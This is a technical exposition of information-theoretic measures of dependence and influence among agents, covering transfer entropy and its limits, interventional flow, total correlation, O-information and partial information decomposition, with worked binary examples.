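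If A influences B through an intermediary C, the transfer entropy from A to B is positive, and changing A does change B. *Causation Entropy Identifies Indirect Influences, Dominance of Neighbors and Anticipatory Couplings* (Sun and Bollt, 2015) treats such indirect links as misleading and removes them using "causation entropy", a form of conditional transfer entropy. This is right for mapping direct connections, but conditioning on C would hide whether A can affect B at all.

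### A source that never varies

If A plays 1 in every round and B copies A, B's own past predicts its next move perfectly. The uncertainty about that move is 0 bits whether or not the observer looks at A, so the transfer entropy from A to B is 0. A still influences B, because B would have copied a 0 if A had played one.

Transfer entropy from A to B cannot exceed the uncertainty about B's next move that remains once B's past is known. Any routine that makes B predictable lowers this limit, whether or not A sustains the routine. In an example from Ay and Polani, A and B start with different moves, and each then copies the other's last move. Both alternate between 0 and 1, so transfer entropy is 0 in both directions. Two agents who ignore each other and reverse their own last move produce the same record from the same start.

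In *Quantifying causal influences*, Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012) use the mutual copying example to argue that transfer entropy is a poor measure of causal strength. They require that when A is B's only cause and nothing else connects them, causal strength should equal the mutual information between A and B, which is 1 bit here. They add that with copying errors, transfer entropy would be positive but still the wrong size.

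The same gap explains why Lizier and Prokopenko found almost no local transfer entropy in the regular background of the rule 54 automaton. Each background cell repeats a cycle of up to four steps, which is too long for a two-state cell to sustain alone. The cells therefore depend on their neighbours, but each cell's past already predicts its next state, so the neighbours' states add almost no information. Similarly, low transfer entropy between two agents who have settled into a routine is weak evidence that they are independent.

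### An effect that belongs to two agents

James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, raise an objection that applies even when no variables are hidden and both agents' moves vary. Their example is the rule that Granger causality failed to detect earlier. A tosses a coin, and B's next move is the exclusive-or of both agents' last moves, which is 1 if they differed and 0 if they matched.

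B's past alone leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about its next move, and adding A's last move removes it. The transfer entropy from A to B is therefore 1 bit. But the observer could also start with A. A's past alone provides 0 bits about B's next move, leaving 1 bit of uncertainty, and adding B's last move removes it. By this calculation, the whole bit comes from B. Both calculations are correct and give a total of 1 bit, differing only in which agent the observer considers last.

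James and colleagues define information flow from A to B as information now in B whose cause lies solely in A's past. By that definition, the flow in this example is zero, so the transfer entropy of 1 bit is an overestimate. They trace the mistake to treating conditioning as subtraction. Conditioning on B's past removes the information that A's past and B's past both provide, but it also adds synergistic information, which is available only from the two pasts together. Transfer entropy therefore includes this synergistic information as well as the information unique to A's past.

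When B instead responds to the exclusive-or of A's and C's coins, the pairwise transfer entropies are 0, as calculated earlier, and the conditional ones are 1 bit each. The conditional values add up to 2 bits, but B's move contains only 1. James and colleagues see this as a problem for the common practice of drawing a network with an arrow for every positive transfer entropy. A network based on pairwise values would leave all three agents unconnected, while one based on conditional values would have two arrows that count the same bit twice. James and colleagues suggest using hypergraphs, in which one link can join three or more agents, and testing for joint dependence before assuming that pairwise links are enough.

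Exclusive-or is an extreme rule, but James and colleagues point out that similar failures arise in Gaussian systems. Their objection concerns how to attribute an effect, and it doesn't show that A has no effect on B. If B's last move was 0, switching A's move from 0 to 1 switches B's next move from 0 to 1. We can fairly say that A influences B here, but not that one bit travelled from A to B. James and colleagues accept transfer entropy as a measure of reduced uncertainty and reject only its interpretation as a flow. *Inter-Scale Information Flow as a Surrogate for Downward Causation* (2017) reports that James and Crutchfield later helped to develop an "intrinsic" transfer entropy that leaves out the synergistic part.

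### The defence: prediction, not causation

Lizier and Prokopenko had answered much of this criticism before it appeared. They argue that transfer entropy measures predictive transfer rather than causal effect, and *Towards a Synergy-based Approach to Measuring Information Modification* (2013) defines information transfer in the same predictive sense. In the exclusive-or example, A's coin gives an observer who already knows B's last move 1 bit of information about B's next move. When the two agents alternate, A's move gives the observer no additional information, regardless of what causes the alternation.

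Some evidence supports this defence. In rule 54, transfer entropy picks out the gliders, which researchers regard as the automaton's way of carrying information across space. The interventional measure gave similar values in the gliders and in the background, because every cell follows the same rule. Transfer entropy is more useful for studying how the automaton computes, but working out what would happen after a change to one cell requires the interventional measure.

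Lizier and Prokopenko, however, count transfer entropy as information transfer only if the source is already known to be one of the target's causes. They also measured it between cells two places apart, although a cell can affect only its immediate neighbours in one step. Local values still reached 6.00 bits, compared with 7.93 bits for adjacent cells, and the two patterns looked much alike. The distant cell was only correlated with the true cause, the cell between it and the target.

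This condition rules out the hidden-driver case, because A does not cause B there and transfer entropy should not have been calculated. But a researcher who has only a record of A and B, and wants to know whether A influences B, cannot establish that the condition holds. The defence therefore preserves the concept but excludes its most common use. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) also distinguishes predictive transfer from causal effect and relies on interventions for the latter.

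### Setting A from outside

Ay and Polani explain their information flow by comparing it to tracing a river. To find out where the river's water goes, one adds a dye that does not occur there naturally and looks for it downstream. Similarly, one can trace A's influence by adding randomness that has no other connection with the system and looking for it in B.

The experimenter first chooses an intervention distribution q(a), the probabilities with which to set A's moves. In each round, the experimenter draws a move from q and makes A play it, whatever A would have done otherwise. As *Directed Information* (2026) explains, such an intervention cuts A off from its usual causes and leaves every other mechanism as it was. The experimenter then records B's next move and calculates the mutual information:

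flow(A→B) = Σ q(a) p(b|â) log₂ [p(b|â) / Σ q(a′) p(b|â′)]

The denominator is the overall probability of B's move across all the interventions. To isolate a direct effect, the experimenter also sets other variables, such as B's last move, and averages the result over their values.

The result depends on the choice of q. Ay and Polani weight A's moves by how often A normally makes them, so their flow measures the "visible" part of an effect. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) uses "effective information", which gives every possible state of the source the same probability, so it depends only on the mechanism. Empowerment takes the maximum over all choices of q. Janzing and colleagues say the first approach measures factual influence and the last measures potential influence. They prefer the factual kind, partly because the effects of moves that A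 rarely makes are hard to estimate.

The table gives recalculated values for the examples. In the last column, the experimenter tosses a coin for A's last move and also fixes B's, then averages over B's two possible moves.

| Example | Transfer entropy A→B | Flow, A's usual probabilities | Flow, fair coin for A | Flow, fair coin for A, B's last move fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden driver C | 1 bit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
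| A always plays 1, B copies A | 0 | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| B plays the exclusive-or of A's and B's last moves | 1 bit | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
| A and B copy each other | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| A and B each reverse their own last move | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the hidden driver, B plays 1 with probability 0.5 whatever the experimenter makes A do. The ratio inside the logarithm is therefore 0.5/0.5 = 1, so the flow is 0.

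When A always plays 1, its usual probabilities put all the weight on that move, so Ay and Polani's information flow is zero, like transfer entropy, even though B depends on A. If a fair coin sets A's move instead, B repeats that move with probability 1, while each of B's moves has probability 0.5 overall, so the flow is log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit.

In the exclusive-or example, setting A alone gives a flow of 0 bits, because B's last move is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and so B's next move is too, whatever A is. When the experimenter also fixes B's last move, A's coin determines B's next move, and the flow is 1 bit. Intervening shows that A has an effect, but not how much of that effect is due to A alone. James and colleagues conjectured that Ay and Polani's measure would share this weakness, and the table supports their conjecture.

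Janzing and colleagues find a further difficulty with Ay and Polani's formula. When the experimenter fixes another variable, the formula weights A's moves by how often A makes them for that variable's value. Suppose C tosses a coin, A copies C with a mistake in one round out of ten, and B plays 1 when A and C differ. Setting A alone gives a flow of 0 bits, and fixing C as well gives 0.469 bits. If A stopped making mistakes, the second figure would also fall to 0, although B's rule would be the same. The same problem arises with the mutual copiers. Ay and Polani report 1 bit while fixing B's whole past. But B's earlier move already determines A's last one, so their formula gives 0 from the second round on. It gives 1 bit if the experimenter fixes only B's latest move.

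Janzing and colleagues instead cut the connection between A and B and leave A itself alone. B then receives random moves with the same overall frequencies as A's, but unrelated to what A or C actually did. They define the strength of the connection as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between B's behaviour before and after the cut. In the example with C, the strength is 1 bit, however rarely A makes mistakes. They compare the cut to handing out a vaccine at random, regardless of who wants it, while keeping the vaccinated share of the population constant. If A always plays 1, the strength is still 0, because the replacement moves are all 1s too.

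### What an intervention costs

The most direct way to obtain p(b|â) is to run an experiment. If a coin with no other connection to the agents decides each of A's moves, no common cause can affect both A and B, so the ordinary mutual information between A's moves and B's next moves equals the flow. With two possible moves and 1,000 independent rounds, the estimate's bias is only 0.0007 bits. Grouping the rounds by B's last move would also reveal the exclusive-or effect.

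Chicharro and Ledberg (2012), in *When Two Become One*, describe two neurons, one of which tends to respond just after the other fires. Injecting current to make the first one fire would show whether it drives the second or whether both receive the same input. But they stress that knowing a connection exists doesn't give the size of its effect in the brain's natural activity, which an intervention usually disrupts. If two agents, A and B, respond to each other, forcing A's moves removes B's influence on A, so the experiment describes a pair without feedback. Chicharro and Ledberg conclude that one part of a system has a well-defined effect on another's natural behaviour only if the first acts independently of the second. This is a serious limit for agents that converse, compete or negotiate.

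A simulator lets the researcher restart from the same state and try each of A's moves. Lizier and Prokopenko needed the automaton's rule to test whether cells two places apart affect each other, because the automaton never produced some of the combinations the calculation required. A simulated result applies to the real agents only as far as the simulator matches them.

If the causal graph is known and every common cause is recorded, the adjustment formula from the first section can replace the experiment. The graph has to come from other knowledge, because different graphs can fit the same data equally well. *TranCIT* (2025) describes a toolbox that applies the cutting method to recorded time series, but it calculates the effect of the cut from observed probabilities, so the same requirements apply. If C were missing from the record, this calculation would give the hidden-driver example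 a strength of 1 bit.

Where none of these is available, Lizier and Prokopenko recommend complete transfer entropy, conditioned on all the target's other causes and only as much of its past as directly affects its next state. For rule 54 this gave 0.521 bits, close to the information flow of 0.523, whereas a history of 16 steps gave 0.193. A minimal history comes closer to measuring causal effect, though a long one is better suited to prediction. The method still fails when crucial combinations of conditions never occur in the observations. For example, a short circuit may start a fire only when flammable material is nearby. If an observer never sees the two together without another trigger present, transfer entropy cannot link the short circuit to the fire.

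### A checklist for published values

*Multi-Method Causal Evidence Synthesis* (2026), the test case here, ranks the possible drivers of an outcome using several methods, including transfer entropy.

- Did anybody set A's moves from outside? If a coin or an experimenter decided them, a reliable positive value is evidence of influence. The test case uses observational data, so its transfer entropy needs outside support.
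- Could A affect B within the delay used? A positive value between agents with no possible channel points to a common cause.
- What could drive both agents, and does the calculation condition on it far enough back? The formula in the test case includes only the outcome's own last value, so a shared driver can raise the score of every candidate that responds to it before the outcome does. It can also mislead other observational methods at the same time, which weakens the value of their agreement.
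- Does B's history cover what its past reveals? The test case uses one step. If older values of the outcome also matter, a candidate that merely reflects them will seem to add information.
- Could the value be due to chance? With 50 shuffles, the smallest p-value the test case can obtain is about 0.02, which is coarse for a comparison of many candidates.
- Did A vary, and did B's past leave any uncertainty to remove? The test case gives a score of zero to every candidate that fails the shuffle test. A powerful driver that hardly changed during the record could be among them.
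- Does A's past predict B without B's past? If it provides almost nothing alone but the transfer entropy is high, the effect depends on both agents, and "flow from A" is the wrong description.
- Which claim does the study make? "A's past improved the prediction of B by 0.2 bits" needs only a sound estimate. "B would have acted differently if A had" needs an intervention, or good reasons to believe that the record includes every common cause.

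## Measuring dependence across a group with total correlation

Transfer entropy applies to one source and one target at a time. Ten agents form 90 ordered pairs, and even all 90 values can miss a dependence that involves three agents jointly, as the exclusive-or examples showed. Total correlation measures dependence across the whole group with one number, but it doesn't indicate the direction of that dependence.

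Satosi Watanabe introduced total correlation in *Information theoretical analysis of multivariate correlation* (1960) to break the dependence in a large set of variables into the dependence within its subsets and the dependence between them. *A Note on the Formation of Concept and of Association by Information-Theoretical Correlation Analysis* (Watanabe, 1961) extended the analysis to how concepts and associations form.

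### Two equivalent definitions

For n agents with moves X₁ to Xₙ, the definition from the first section becomes:

TC = H(X₁) + … + H(Xₙ) − H(X₁,…,Xₙ)

The last term, the joint entropy, is the uncertainty about everyone's moves taken together. If the moves depend on each other, some combinations are rarer than they would be if the moves were independent. The joint entropy is then less than the sum of the individual entropies, so the difference is positive.

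The same quantity is a Kullback-Leibler divergence between the actual joint probabilities and those of independent agents:

TC = Σ p(x₁,…,xₙ) log₂ [p(x₁,…,xₙ) / (p(x₁) × … × p(xₙ))]

*Generalized Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Varley, 2023) explains such a divergence as the information someone gains by replacing a prior belief with a new one. For total correlation, the prior belief is that every agent acts independently of the others.

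Total correlation excludes constraints that apply to a single agent. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying high-order interdependencies via multivariate extensions of the mutual information*, compare two pairs of binary variables, each pair with a joint entropy of 1 bit. In the first pair, the variables always take opposite values. Each has an entropy of 1 bit, so the total correlation is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. In the second pair, one variable is random and the other is always 0. Their entropies are 1 and 0 bits, so the total correlation is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 bits.

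A total correlation of zero means the agents are fully independent, which is a stronger condition than pairwise independence. *Topological Information Data Analysis* (2019) gives an equivalent test that requires 2ⁿ − n − 1 quantities to be zero, one for each subset of two or more variables. That is 4 quantities for three agents and 1,013 for ten.

### Dividing a group into subgroups

If we split a group into two subgroups, S and T, its total correlation is the sum of three terms:

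TC(group) = TC(S) + TC(T) + I(S;T)

*Estimating Total Correlation with Mutual Information Estimators* (2020) proves this by splitting the logarithm in the second definition into three parts.

For example, suppose there are two teams of three agents. In the first team, the leader tosses a fair coin and the other two copy the result. The second team's leader copies the first leader but makes a mistake in one round out of ten, and the other two members copy their own leader. Each team has a total correlation of 3 − 1 = 2 bits. The noisy copying between the leaders gives the teams 0.531 bits of mutual information, so the six agents have a total correlation of 2 + 2 + 0.531 = 4.531 bits.

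We could also divide the same agents into three mixed pairs, each with one member from each team. Each pair has 0.531 bits of mutual information, which makes 1.593 bits for all three. The dependence between the pairs, which is the sum of their joint entropies minus the joint entropy of all six agents, is 2.938 bits. The total is again 4.531 bits.

Watanabe proved that this works for any scheme that divides a group into subsets, then into smaller subsets, and so on down to individuals. The correlations at all the branching points always add up to the total correlation. *The Design of Global Correlation Quantifiers and Continuous Notions of Statistical Sufficiency* (2019) restates his theorem.

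The total correlation is the same however we divide the group, but the share that lies between subgroups changes with the division. When we split the six agents by team, 12 percent of the total lies between subgroups, compared with 65 percent when we split them into the mixed pairs. We can therefore look for a group's natural divisions by searching for splits that leave little dependence between the parts.

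### Three groups of three agents

Suppose three agents, A, B and C, each choose 0 or 1. In all three groups below, each agent chooses 0 and 1 equally often, so their individual entropies add up to 3 bits.

- In the copying group, A tosses a coin, and B and C copy the result. Only two joint outcomes occur, each half the time. The joint entropy is 1 bit, and the total correlation is 3 − 1 = 2 bits.
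- In the pair group, A tosses a coin, B copies it, and C tosses a separate coin. Four outcomes are equally likely, so the joint entropy is 2 bits and the total correlation is 3 − 2 = 1 bit.
- In the exclusive-or group, A and C toss separate coins, and B plays 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Four outcomes are again equally likely, and the total correlation is again 1 bit.

The last two groups have the same total correlation but different structures. In the pair group, all the dependence is between A and B, so removing C doesn't change it. In the exclusive-or group, any two agents are independent, so removing any one agent eliminates the dependence.

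Building up the groups one agent at a time shows the difference. *Multivariate information measures* (2011) derives the formula for three variables:

TC = I(X₁;X₂) + I(X₁,X₂;X₃)

In the exclusive-or group, the first two agents add 0 bits and the third adds 1 bit, whatever the order. In the pair group, if A and B come first, the second agent adds 1 bit and the third adds 0, but if A and C come first, the second adds 0 bits and the third adds 1. The two groups can therefore look the same if only one order is checked.

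### Dual total correlation and the O-information

A second measure, dual total correlation, separates the two groups without going through the orders. Te Sun Han introduced it in the 1970s:

DTC = H(X₁,…,Xₙ) − Σ H(Xᵢ | all the others)

Each agent's conditional entropy is the uncertainty about that agent that remains after observing all the others. Subtracting the sum of these conditional entropies from the joint entropy leaves the uncertainty that several agents share.

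In the copying group, any agent's move reveals the others', so no agent has private uncertainty and the dual total correlation is the full joint entropy of 1 bit. In the pair group, the joint entropy is 2 bits, but C's coin is private, so subtracting its 1 bit leaves 1 bit. In the exclusive-or group, any two moves determine the third, so again no agent has private uncertainty and the dual total correlation is the full joint entropy of 2 bits.

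Rosas and colleagues define the O-information as the difference between the two measures:

O = TC − DTC

The O in O-information stands for "organisational". Rosas and colleagues interpret total correlation as the strength of the constraints that bind the agents and dual total correlation as the amount of randomness they share. Copying requires many constraints to keep all the agents in the same state but leaves little shared randomness, so the O-information is positive and the group is "redundancy-dominated". Exclusive-or imposes only one constraint and leaves a lot of shared randomness, so the O-information is negative and the group is "synergy-dominated".

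| Group | Joint entropy | Total correlation | Dual total correlation | O-information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and C copy A | 1 bit | 2 bits | 1 bit | +1 bit: redundancy-dominated |
| B copies A, C is independent | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0: balanced |
| B is the exclusive-or of A and C | 2 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits | −1 bit: synergy-dominated |

Adding the two measures instead of subtracting them gives the S-information, a measure of overall dependence. *Hyperharmonic analysis for the study of high-order information-theoretic signals* (2020) mentions its nickname, "very mutual information". The S-information is 3 bits for both the copying group and the exclusive-or group, so it does not distinguish redundancy from synergy.

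For two agents, the O-information is always zero. For three, it equals interaction information, the older measure that mixes redundancy and synergy, but the two differ in larger groups. If all but one of n agents choose 0 or 1 by tossing fair coins, and the last plays 1 only when an odd number of the others do, interaction information alternates between −1 and +1 as the group grows, while the O-information is −(n − 2) bits and so falls steadily. Rosas and colleagues prove that this is the minimum for n binary agents and that only this rule reaches it. The maximum, n − 2 bits, occurs only when all the agents copy one fair coin.

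Values near these extremes also constrain the dependence within smaller subgroups. Among five binary agents, the O-information ranges from −3 to +3 bits. At +2.5 bits, every pair must have at least 0.5 bits of mutual information, and at −2.5 bits, no pair can have more than 0.5 bits. Values between −2 and +2 bits place no limit on pairs.

Some evidence suggests that the sign of the O-information reflects how a system's parts interact. Rosas and colleagues simulated groups of five spins (units with two possible states) that interacted with random strengths. When the spins interacted only in pairs, the O-information was usually close to zero. It became negative as the researchers added interactions among three or more spins.

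### Different groups with the same values

An O-information of zero can mean that redundancy and synergy cancel out. Suppose six agents form two independent groups of three, one a copying group and the other an exclusive-or group. Total correlation and dual total correlation both add across independent groups, so total correlation is 2 + 1 = 3 bits, dual total correlation is 1 + 2 = 3 bits, and the O-information is 0. Three separate pairs, each with one agent copying the other, give the same three values. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) describes the O-information as a net balance that does not separate synergy from redundancy.

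Calculating the O-information for every set of three agents distinguishes these two cases. In the first, one trio has +1 bit and another has −1 bit. In the second, all twenty trios have 0.

Some systems also have different dependence structures that no combination of entropies can distinguish. *The Partial Entropy Decomposition* (Ince, 2017) discusses two such systems from James and Crutchfield, each with three variables and 3 bits of joint entropy. Each variable can be treated as an agent that makes two binary choices per round. In the first system, each pair of agents has its own coin, and both members play its result as one of their choices. In the second, all three agents copy a common coin for one choice and follow the exclusive-or rule for the other. In both systems, every agent has 2 bits of entropy and every pair has 3. Total correlation and dual total correlation are therefore 3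 bits each in both, although the first system consists entirely of pairwise links and the second has no links that are only pairwise. Ince responds by splitting the joint entropy into shared, unique and synergistic parts, along the lines of partial information decomposition.

### No direction and no time order

Total correlation treats all agents alike. The copying group has a total correlation of 2 bits whether B and C copy A, A and B copy C, or all three follow a radio announcement. The exclusive-or group is just as ambiguous, because each agent's move is the exclusive-or of the other two agents' moves. In either group, a record of the moves is not enough to tell which agent was responding.

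Shuffling whole rounds also leaves total correlation unchanged, so it can miss influence that acts with a delay. Suppose A tosses a fair coin in every round, B plays A's previous move, and C plays B's previous move. The three moves in any one round come from three separate tosses, so their total correlation is 0. Shifting B's record back by one round and C's by two aligns the copies with the original tosses, and the total correlation becomes 2 bits. Even then, the direction of influence has to be inferred from the shifts that were needed, because total correlation doesn't show it.

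Some related measures, such as the redundancy-synergy index, have a target variable. The index compares the information that the sources provide about the target separately with the information they provide together. *Characterising directed and undirected metrics of high-order interdependence* (2024) shows that it equals the O-information for three variables but generally differs for more. However, the analyst chooses the target, so the index cannot establish that the sources influence it.

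### How group size limits the estimates

The maximum total correlation increases with group size. Three agents who all copy the same fair coin flip have a total correlation of 2 bits, while ten have 9 bits. Dividing by the maximum, (n − 1) log₂ m for n agents with m possible moves each, makes groups of different sizes easier to compare but doesn't correct for sampling bias. *Unbiased Multivariate Correlation Analysis* argues that a good measure should be comparable, interpretable, scalable and unbiased, and that the measure it proposes is the first to meet all four requirements.

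With m possible values per agent, k agents have mᵏ joint outcomes, so as k grows, records quickly become too short to estimate the probability of each outcome. Rosas and colleagues analysed four-part music by Bach and Corelli. Each part could take 13 values (twelve notes or silence), which allows 28,561 different chords. The Bach chorales provided about 40,000 observations, or 1.4 per possible chord, and Corelli's pieces provided about 80,000. The researchers sampled at the shortest note length, so a held chord counts several times and there are fewer independent observations than these totals.

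Suppose ten agents toss separate fair coins for 1,000 rounds. Total correlation, dual total correlation and O-information should all be zero, but 1,000 rounds are too few to sample the 1,024 possible outcomes well. The plug-in estimate of the joint entropy averages 9.16 bits instead of 10. Total correlation then averages 0.84 bits and dual total correlation 3.39 bits, so the O-information averages −2.56 bits and the independent agents appear strongly synergistic. Riedl and Rosas also caution that O-information estimates have biases.

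We can detect this bias with surrogate data, made by shuffling or shifting each agent's record separately, but surrogates cannot make up for missing data. If 20 agents each toss a coin for 1,000 rounds, nearly every round gives a different joint outcome. The estimated joint entropy cannot exceed log₂ 1,000 = 9.97 bits, so the estimated total correlation is about 10 bits. If the last agent instead played the exclusive-or of the other nineteen, the estimate would still be about 10 bits, and a shuffle test would almost certainly miss the dependence. If all twenty agents copied one coin, 1,000 rounds would easily be enough to detect the dependence, because only two joint outcomes would occur. In short records, widespread copying is therefore much easier to detect than synergy among many agents.

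Assuming that the variables are jointly Gaussian reduces the amount of data required. Total correlation then depends only on the correlations between pairs, and ten agents have 45 pairs. But in the exclusive-or group every pairwise correlation is zero, so the Gaussian formula would give a total correlation of zero rather than 1 bit.

Another option is to analyse small subgroups. Ten agents form 120 trios, each with eight possible outcomes. With 1,000 rounds, the average bias in a trio's total correlation is about 0.003 bits, small enough for a shuffle test to detect weak dependence. Testing trios cannot reveal dependence that appears only among four or more agents, such as when one agent plays the exclusive-or of three others. With a short record, it is sensible to test trios first and move to larger subgroups only while the number of rounds remains well above the number of possible outcomes.

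## Separating unique, redundant and synergistic information

Redundancy and synergy can cancel out in interaction information, which McGill introduced in 1954, just as they can in the O-information. Williams and Beer developed partial information decomposition to overcome this. With A and C as sources and B as the target, interaction information is the change in A's information about B when the observer also knows C:

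interaction information = I(A;B|C) − I(A;B) = I(A,C;B) − I(A;B) − I(C;B)

If A and C toss separate coins and B plays their exclusive-or, the value is 1 − 0 = +1 bit. If A, B and C all play the result of one coin, it is 0 − 1 = −1 bit. Williams and Beer objected that it is unclear what it could mean for one variable to provide negative information about another. (For three variables, many authors reverse the sign and call the measure co-information. The reversed version is the one that equals the O-information.)

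A value of zero is also hard to interpret, because redundancy and synergy can cancel out. Suppose A's move shows the results of two coins, one shared with C and one private. C's move shows the shared coin and a private coin of its own. In each round, B makes one choice by copying the shared coin and another by taking the exclusive-or of the two private coins. Separately, A and C each give 1 bit about B, and together they give 2 bits, so the interaction information is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, the same as for agents who have nothing to do with B. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (Harder, Salge and Polani, 2012) uses this rule as a test case, in which a good measure should find 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy.

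With three sources, even the sign of the interaction information no longer distinguishes synergy from redundancy. The interaction information is +1 bit if B plays 1 when an odd number of three coin-tossing agents do, and it is also +1 bit if B and the three agents all copy one coin. dit's *Partial Information Decomposition*, a documentation page for the dit package, gives the same pair of values as a warning against reading synergy or redundancy from the sign.

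### Three equations, four unknowns

With R for the redundant part, U(A) and U(C) for the unique parts and S for the synergistic part, the decomposition for two sources is:

I(A;B) = R + U(A)

I(C;B) = R + U(C)

I(A,C;B) = R + U(A) + U(C) + S

We can calculate all three values on the left from the joint probabilities, but there are four unknowns on the right. As Finn and Lizier (2018), in *Pointwise Partial Information Decomposition Using the Specificity and Ambiguity Lattices*, explain, Shannon's theory has no fourth quantity to settle the matter, so somebody has to define one of the parts. Once R is known, the rest follows by subtraction:

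U(A) = I(A;B) − R

U(C) = I(C;B) − R

S = I(A,C;B) − I(A;B) − I(C;B) + R

If we raise R by 0.1 bits, both unique parts fall by 0.1 and S rises by 0.1. The difference S − R stays the same and equals the interaction information. A negative value therefore means that redundancy exceeds synergy, though synergy can still be present.

If no part may be negative, the equations also require R to be at most the smaller of I(A;B) and I(C;B), and at least I(A;B) + I(C;B) − I(A,C;B). Sometimes these limits leave only one possible value for R, so the choice of redundancy definition makes no difference.

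### The redundancy function I_min

Williams and Beer define redundancy with a function called I_min. It calculates how much information each source gives about each outcome, takes the smallest amount for each outcome, and averages those amounts over the outcomes.

1. For each of B's possible moves b, calculate the specific information from each source. For A this is Σ p(a|b) log₂ [p(b|a) / p(b)], summed over A's moves.
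2. For each b, keep the smaller of A's value and C's value.
3. Weight these minimums by p(b) and add them up.

In the copied bit, A, B and C all play the move set by one coin flip. When B plays 0, A has also played 0. Knowing A's move raises the probability of B's move from 0.5 to 1, so A's specific information is log₂ (1/0.5) = 1 bit. C's specific information is also 1 bit, and both values are the same when B plays 1. The minimum is therefore always 1 bit, so the redundancy R is 1 bit. Each source alone gives 1 bit about B, all of it redundant, so the unique parts are 0. Both sources together also give 1 bit, so the synergy is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0.

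For the exclusive-or of two fair coins, seeing A's move leaves the probability of either move by B at 0.5. The specific information is log₂ (0.5/0.5) = 0 for every source and outcome, so the redundancy R is 0. Together the sources give 1 bit, all of it synergy.

In the AND rule, A and C each play 0 or 1 by tossing a fair coin, and B plays 1 only if both play 1. B therefore plays 1 a quarter of the time, and its move has an entropy of 0.811 bits. A's and C's moves together determine B's, so they jointly give 0.811 bits of information about it. If A plays 0, B must play 0, and if A plays 1, B's move depends on C's coin. Knowing A's move therefore leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty on average, so A alone gives 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits, and so does C.

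When B plays 1, A must have played 1, which raises the probability of B's move from 0.25 to 0.5 and gives 1 bit. When B plays 0, A has played 0 two times in three, giving log₂ (1/0.75) = 0.415 bits, and 1 otherwise, giving log₂ (0.5/0.75) = −0.585 bits. The average is 0.082 bits. C's values are the same by symmetry, so

R = 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.082 = 0.311 bits

The redundancy of 0.311 bits equals all the information that A or C provides alone, so the unique parts are 0 and the synergy is 0.811 − 0.311 − 0.311 + 0.311 = 0.5 bits. The interaction information is +0.189 bits, and *Multivariate information measures* notes that a positive value is traditionally read as synergy alone.

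Harder and colleagues call the redundancy between two independent coins "mechanistic redundancy", because it comes from B's rule and not from any link between the sources. An observer who sees a 0 from either agent knows that B will play 0. *Quantifying synergistic information remains an unsolved problem* (2011) argues instead that independent sources cannot be redundant, which would give 0.311 bits of unique information from each source and 0.189 bits of synergy. Both answers satisfy the three equations, since the limits allow any R from 0 to 0.311. In *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) count at least 19 approaches to the decomposition and find no consensus on which is best.

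An example from Williams and Beer shows why they take the minimum separately for each outcome. A and C never both play 1, and the three remaining combinations are equally likely. B plays 0 if both play 0, 1 if only C plays 1, and 2 if only A does. A and C each give 0.918 bits about B's move on average, so taking the smaller average would count all of that information as redundant. But A playing 1 identifies outcome 2, which C's move alone never does. A gives 1.585 bits about that outcome and C gives 0.585, and for outcome 1 the values are swapped. Both give 0.585 bits about outcome 0. The minimum is therefore 0.585 bits for every outcome, which leaves a third of a bit of unique information for each source and a third of a bit of synergy.

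| B's rule | From A alone | From C alone | From both | R | U(A) | U(C) | S | Interaction information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C play the same coin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| AND | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.811 | 0.311 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.189 |
| A and C never both play 1 | 0.918 | 0.918 | 1.585 | 0.585 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | −0.252 |
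| Shared coin and exclusive-or | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The decomposition depends on which agent is the target. If A is the target in the fourth example and B and C are the sources, B's move already identifies A's. C's move adds no further information, so the synergy is 0 instead of a third of a bit.

### The axioms

Williams and Beer expected any redundancy function to share three properties of I_min. Finn and Lizier note that Williams and Beer discussed them only as properties in the original paper and stated them as axioms later.

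- Symmetry: the order in which we list the sources makes no difference.
- Self-redundancy: the redundancy of a single source is its mutual information with the target.
- Monotonicity: adding a source to the list never increases redundancy, and leaves it unchanged if the new source contains one already listed.

I_min satisfies all three because it takes a minimum. Reordering a list doesn't change its minimum, and adding a value can't raise it. With only one source, I_min is the average of that source's specific information, which equals the mutual information. Knowing C's move as well as A's never lowers the specific information about an outcome, so adding "A and C together" to a list that includes A doesn't change the minimum.

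Together the axioms keep redundancy between zero and the information from the least informative source, but they do not guarantee that the other parts are non-negative. Williams and Beer proved that separately for I_min. In *Bits and Pieces*, Gutknecht, Wibral and Makkeh (2020) derive symmetry, self-redundancy and the rule about sources that contain other sources from the simpler idea that each part either belongs or does not belong to the information each group of sources provides. They reject the requirement that redundancy never increase. Many functions satisfy the axioms, so the axioms do not settle which one to use.

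### Three or more sources

With a third source, D, information can be redundant and synergistic at once. Suppose C and D toss coins, A plays the exclusive-or of their results, and B copies A. An observer can learn B's move from A alone or from C and D together, but not from C or D alone. Williams and Beer write this information as {A}{CD}, where each pair of braces encloses a group of sources that provides it.

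By the monotonicity axiom, a list never needs a group that contains another group in the list. {A}{AC} means the same as {A}, for instance. For three sources, 18 lists remain:

| Where the information is available | Example | Number of parts |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the three agents alone | {A}{C}{D} | 1 |
| Each of two agents alone | {A}{C} | 3 |
| One agent alone, or the other two together | {A}{CD} | 3 |
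| One agent alone, and nowhere else | {A} | 3 |
| Any two agents together | {AC}{AD}{CD} | 1 |
| Either of two pairs | {AC}{AD} | 3 |
| One pair only | {AC} | 3 |
| Only all three agents together | {ACD} | 1 |

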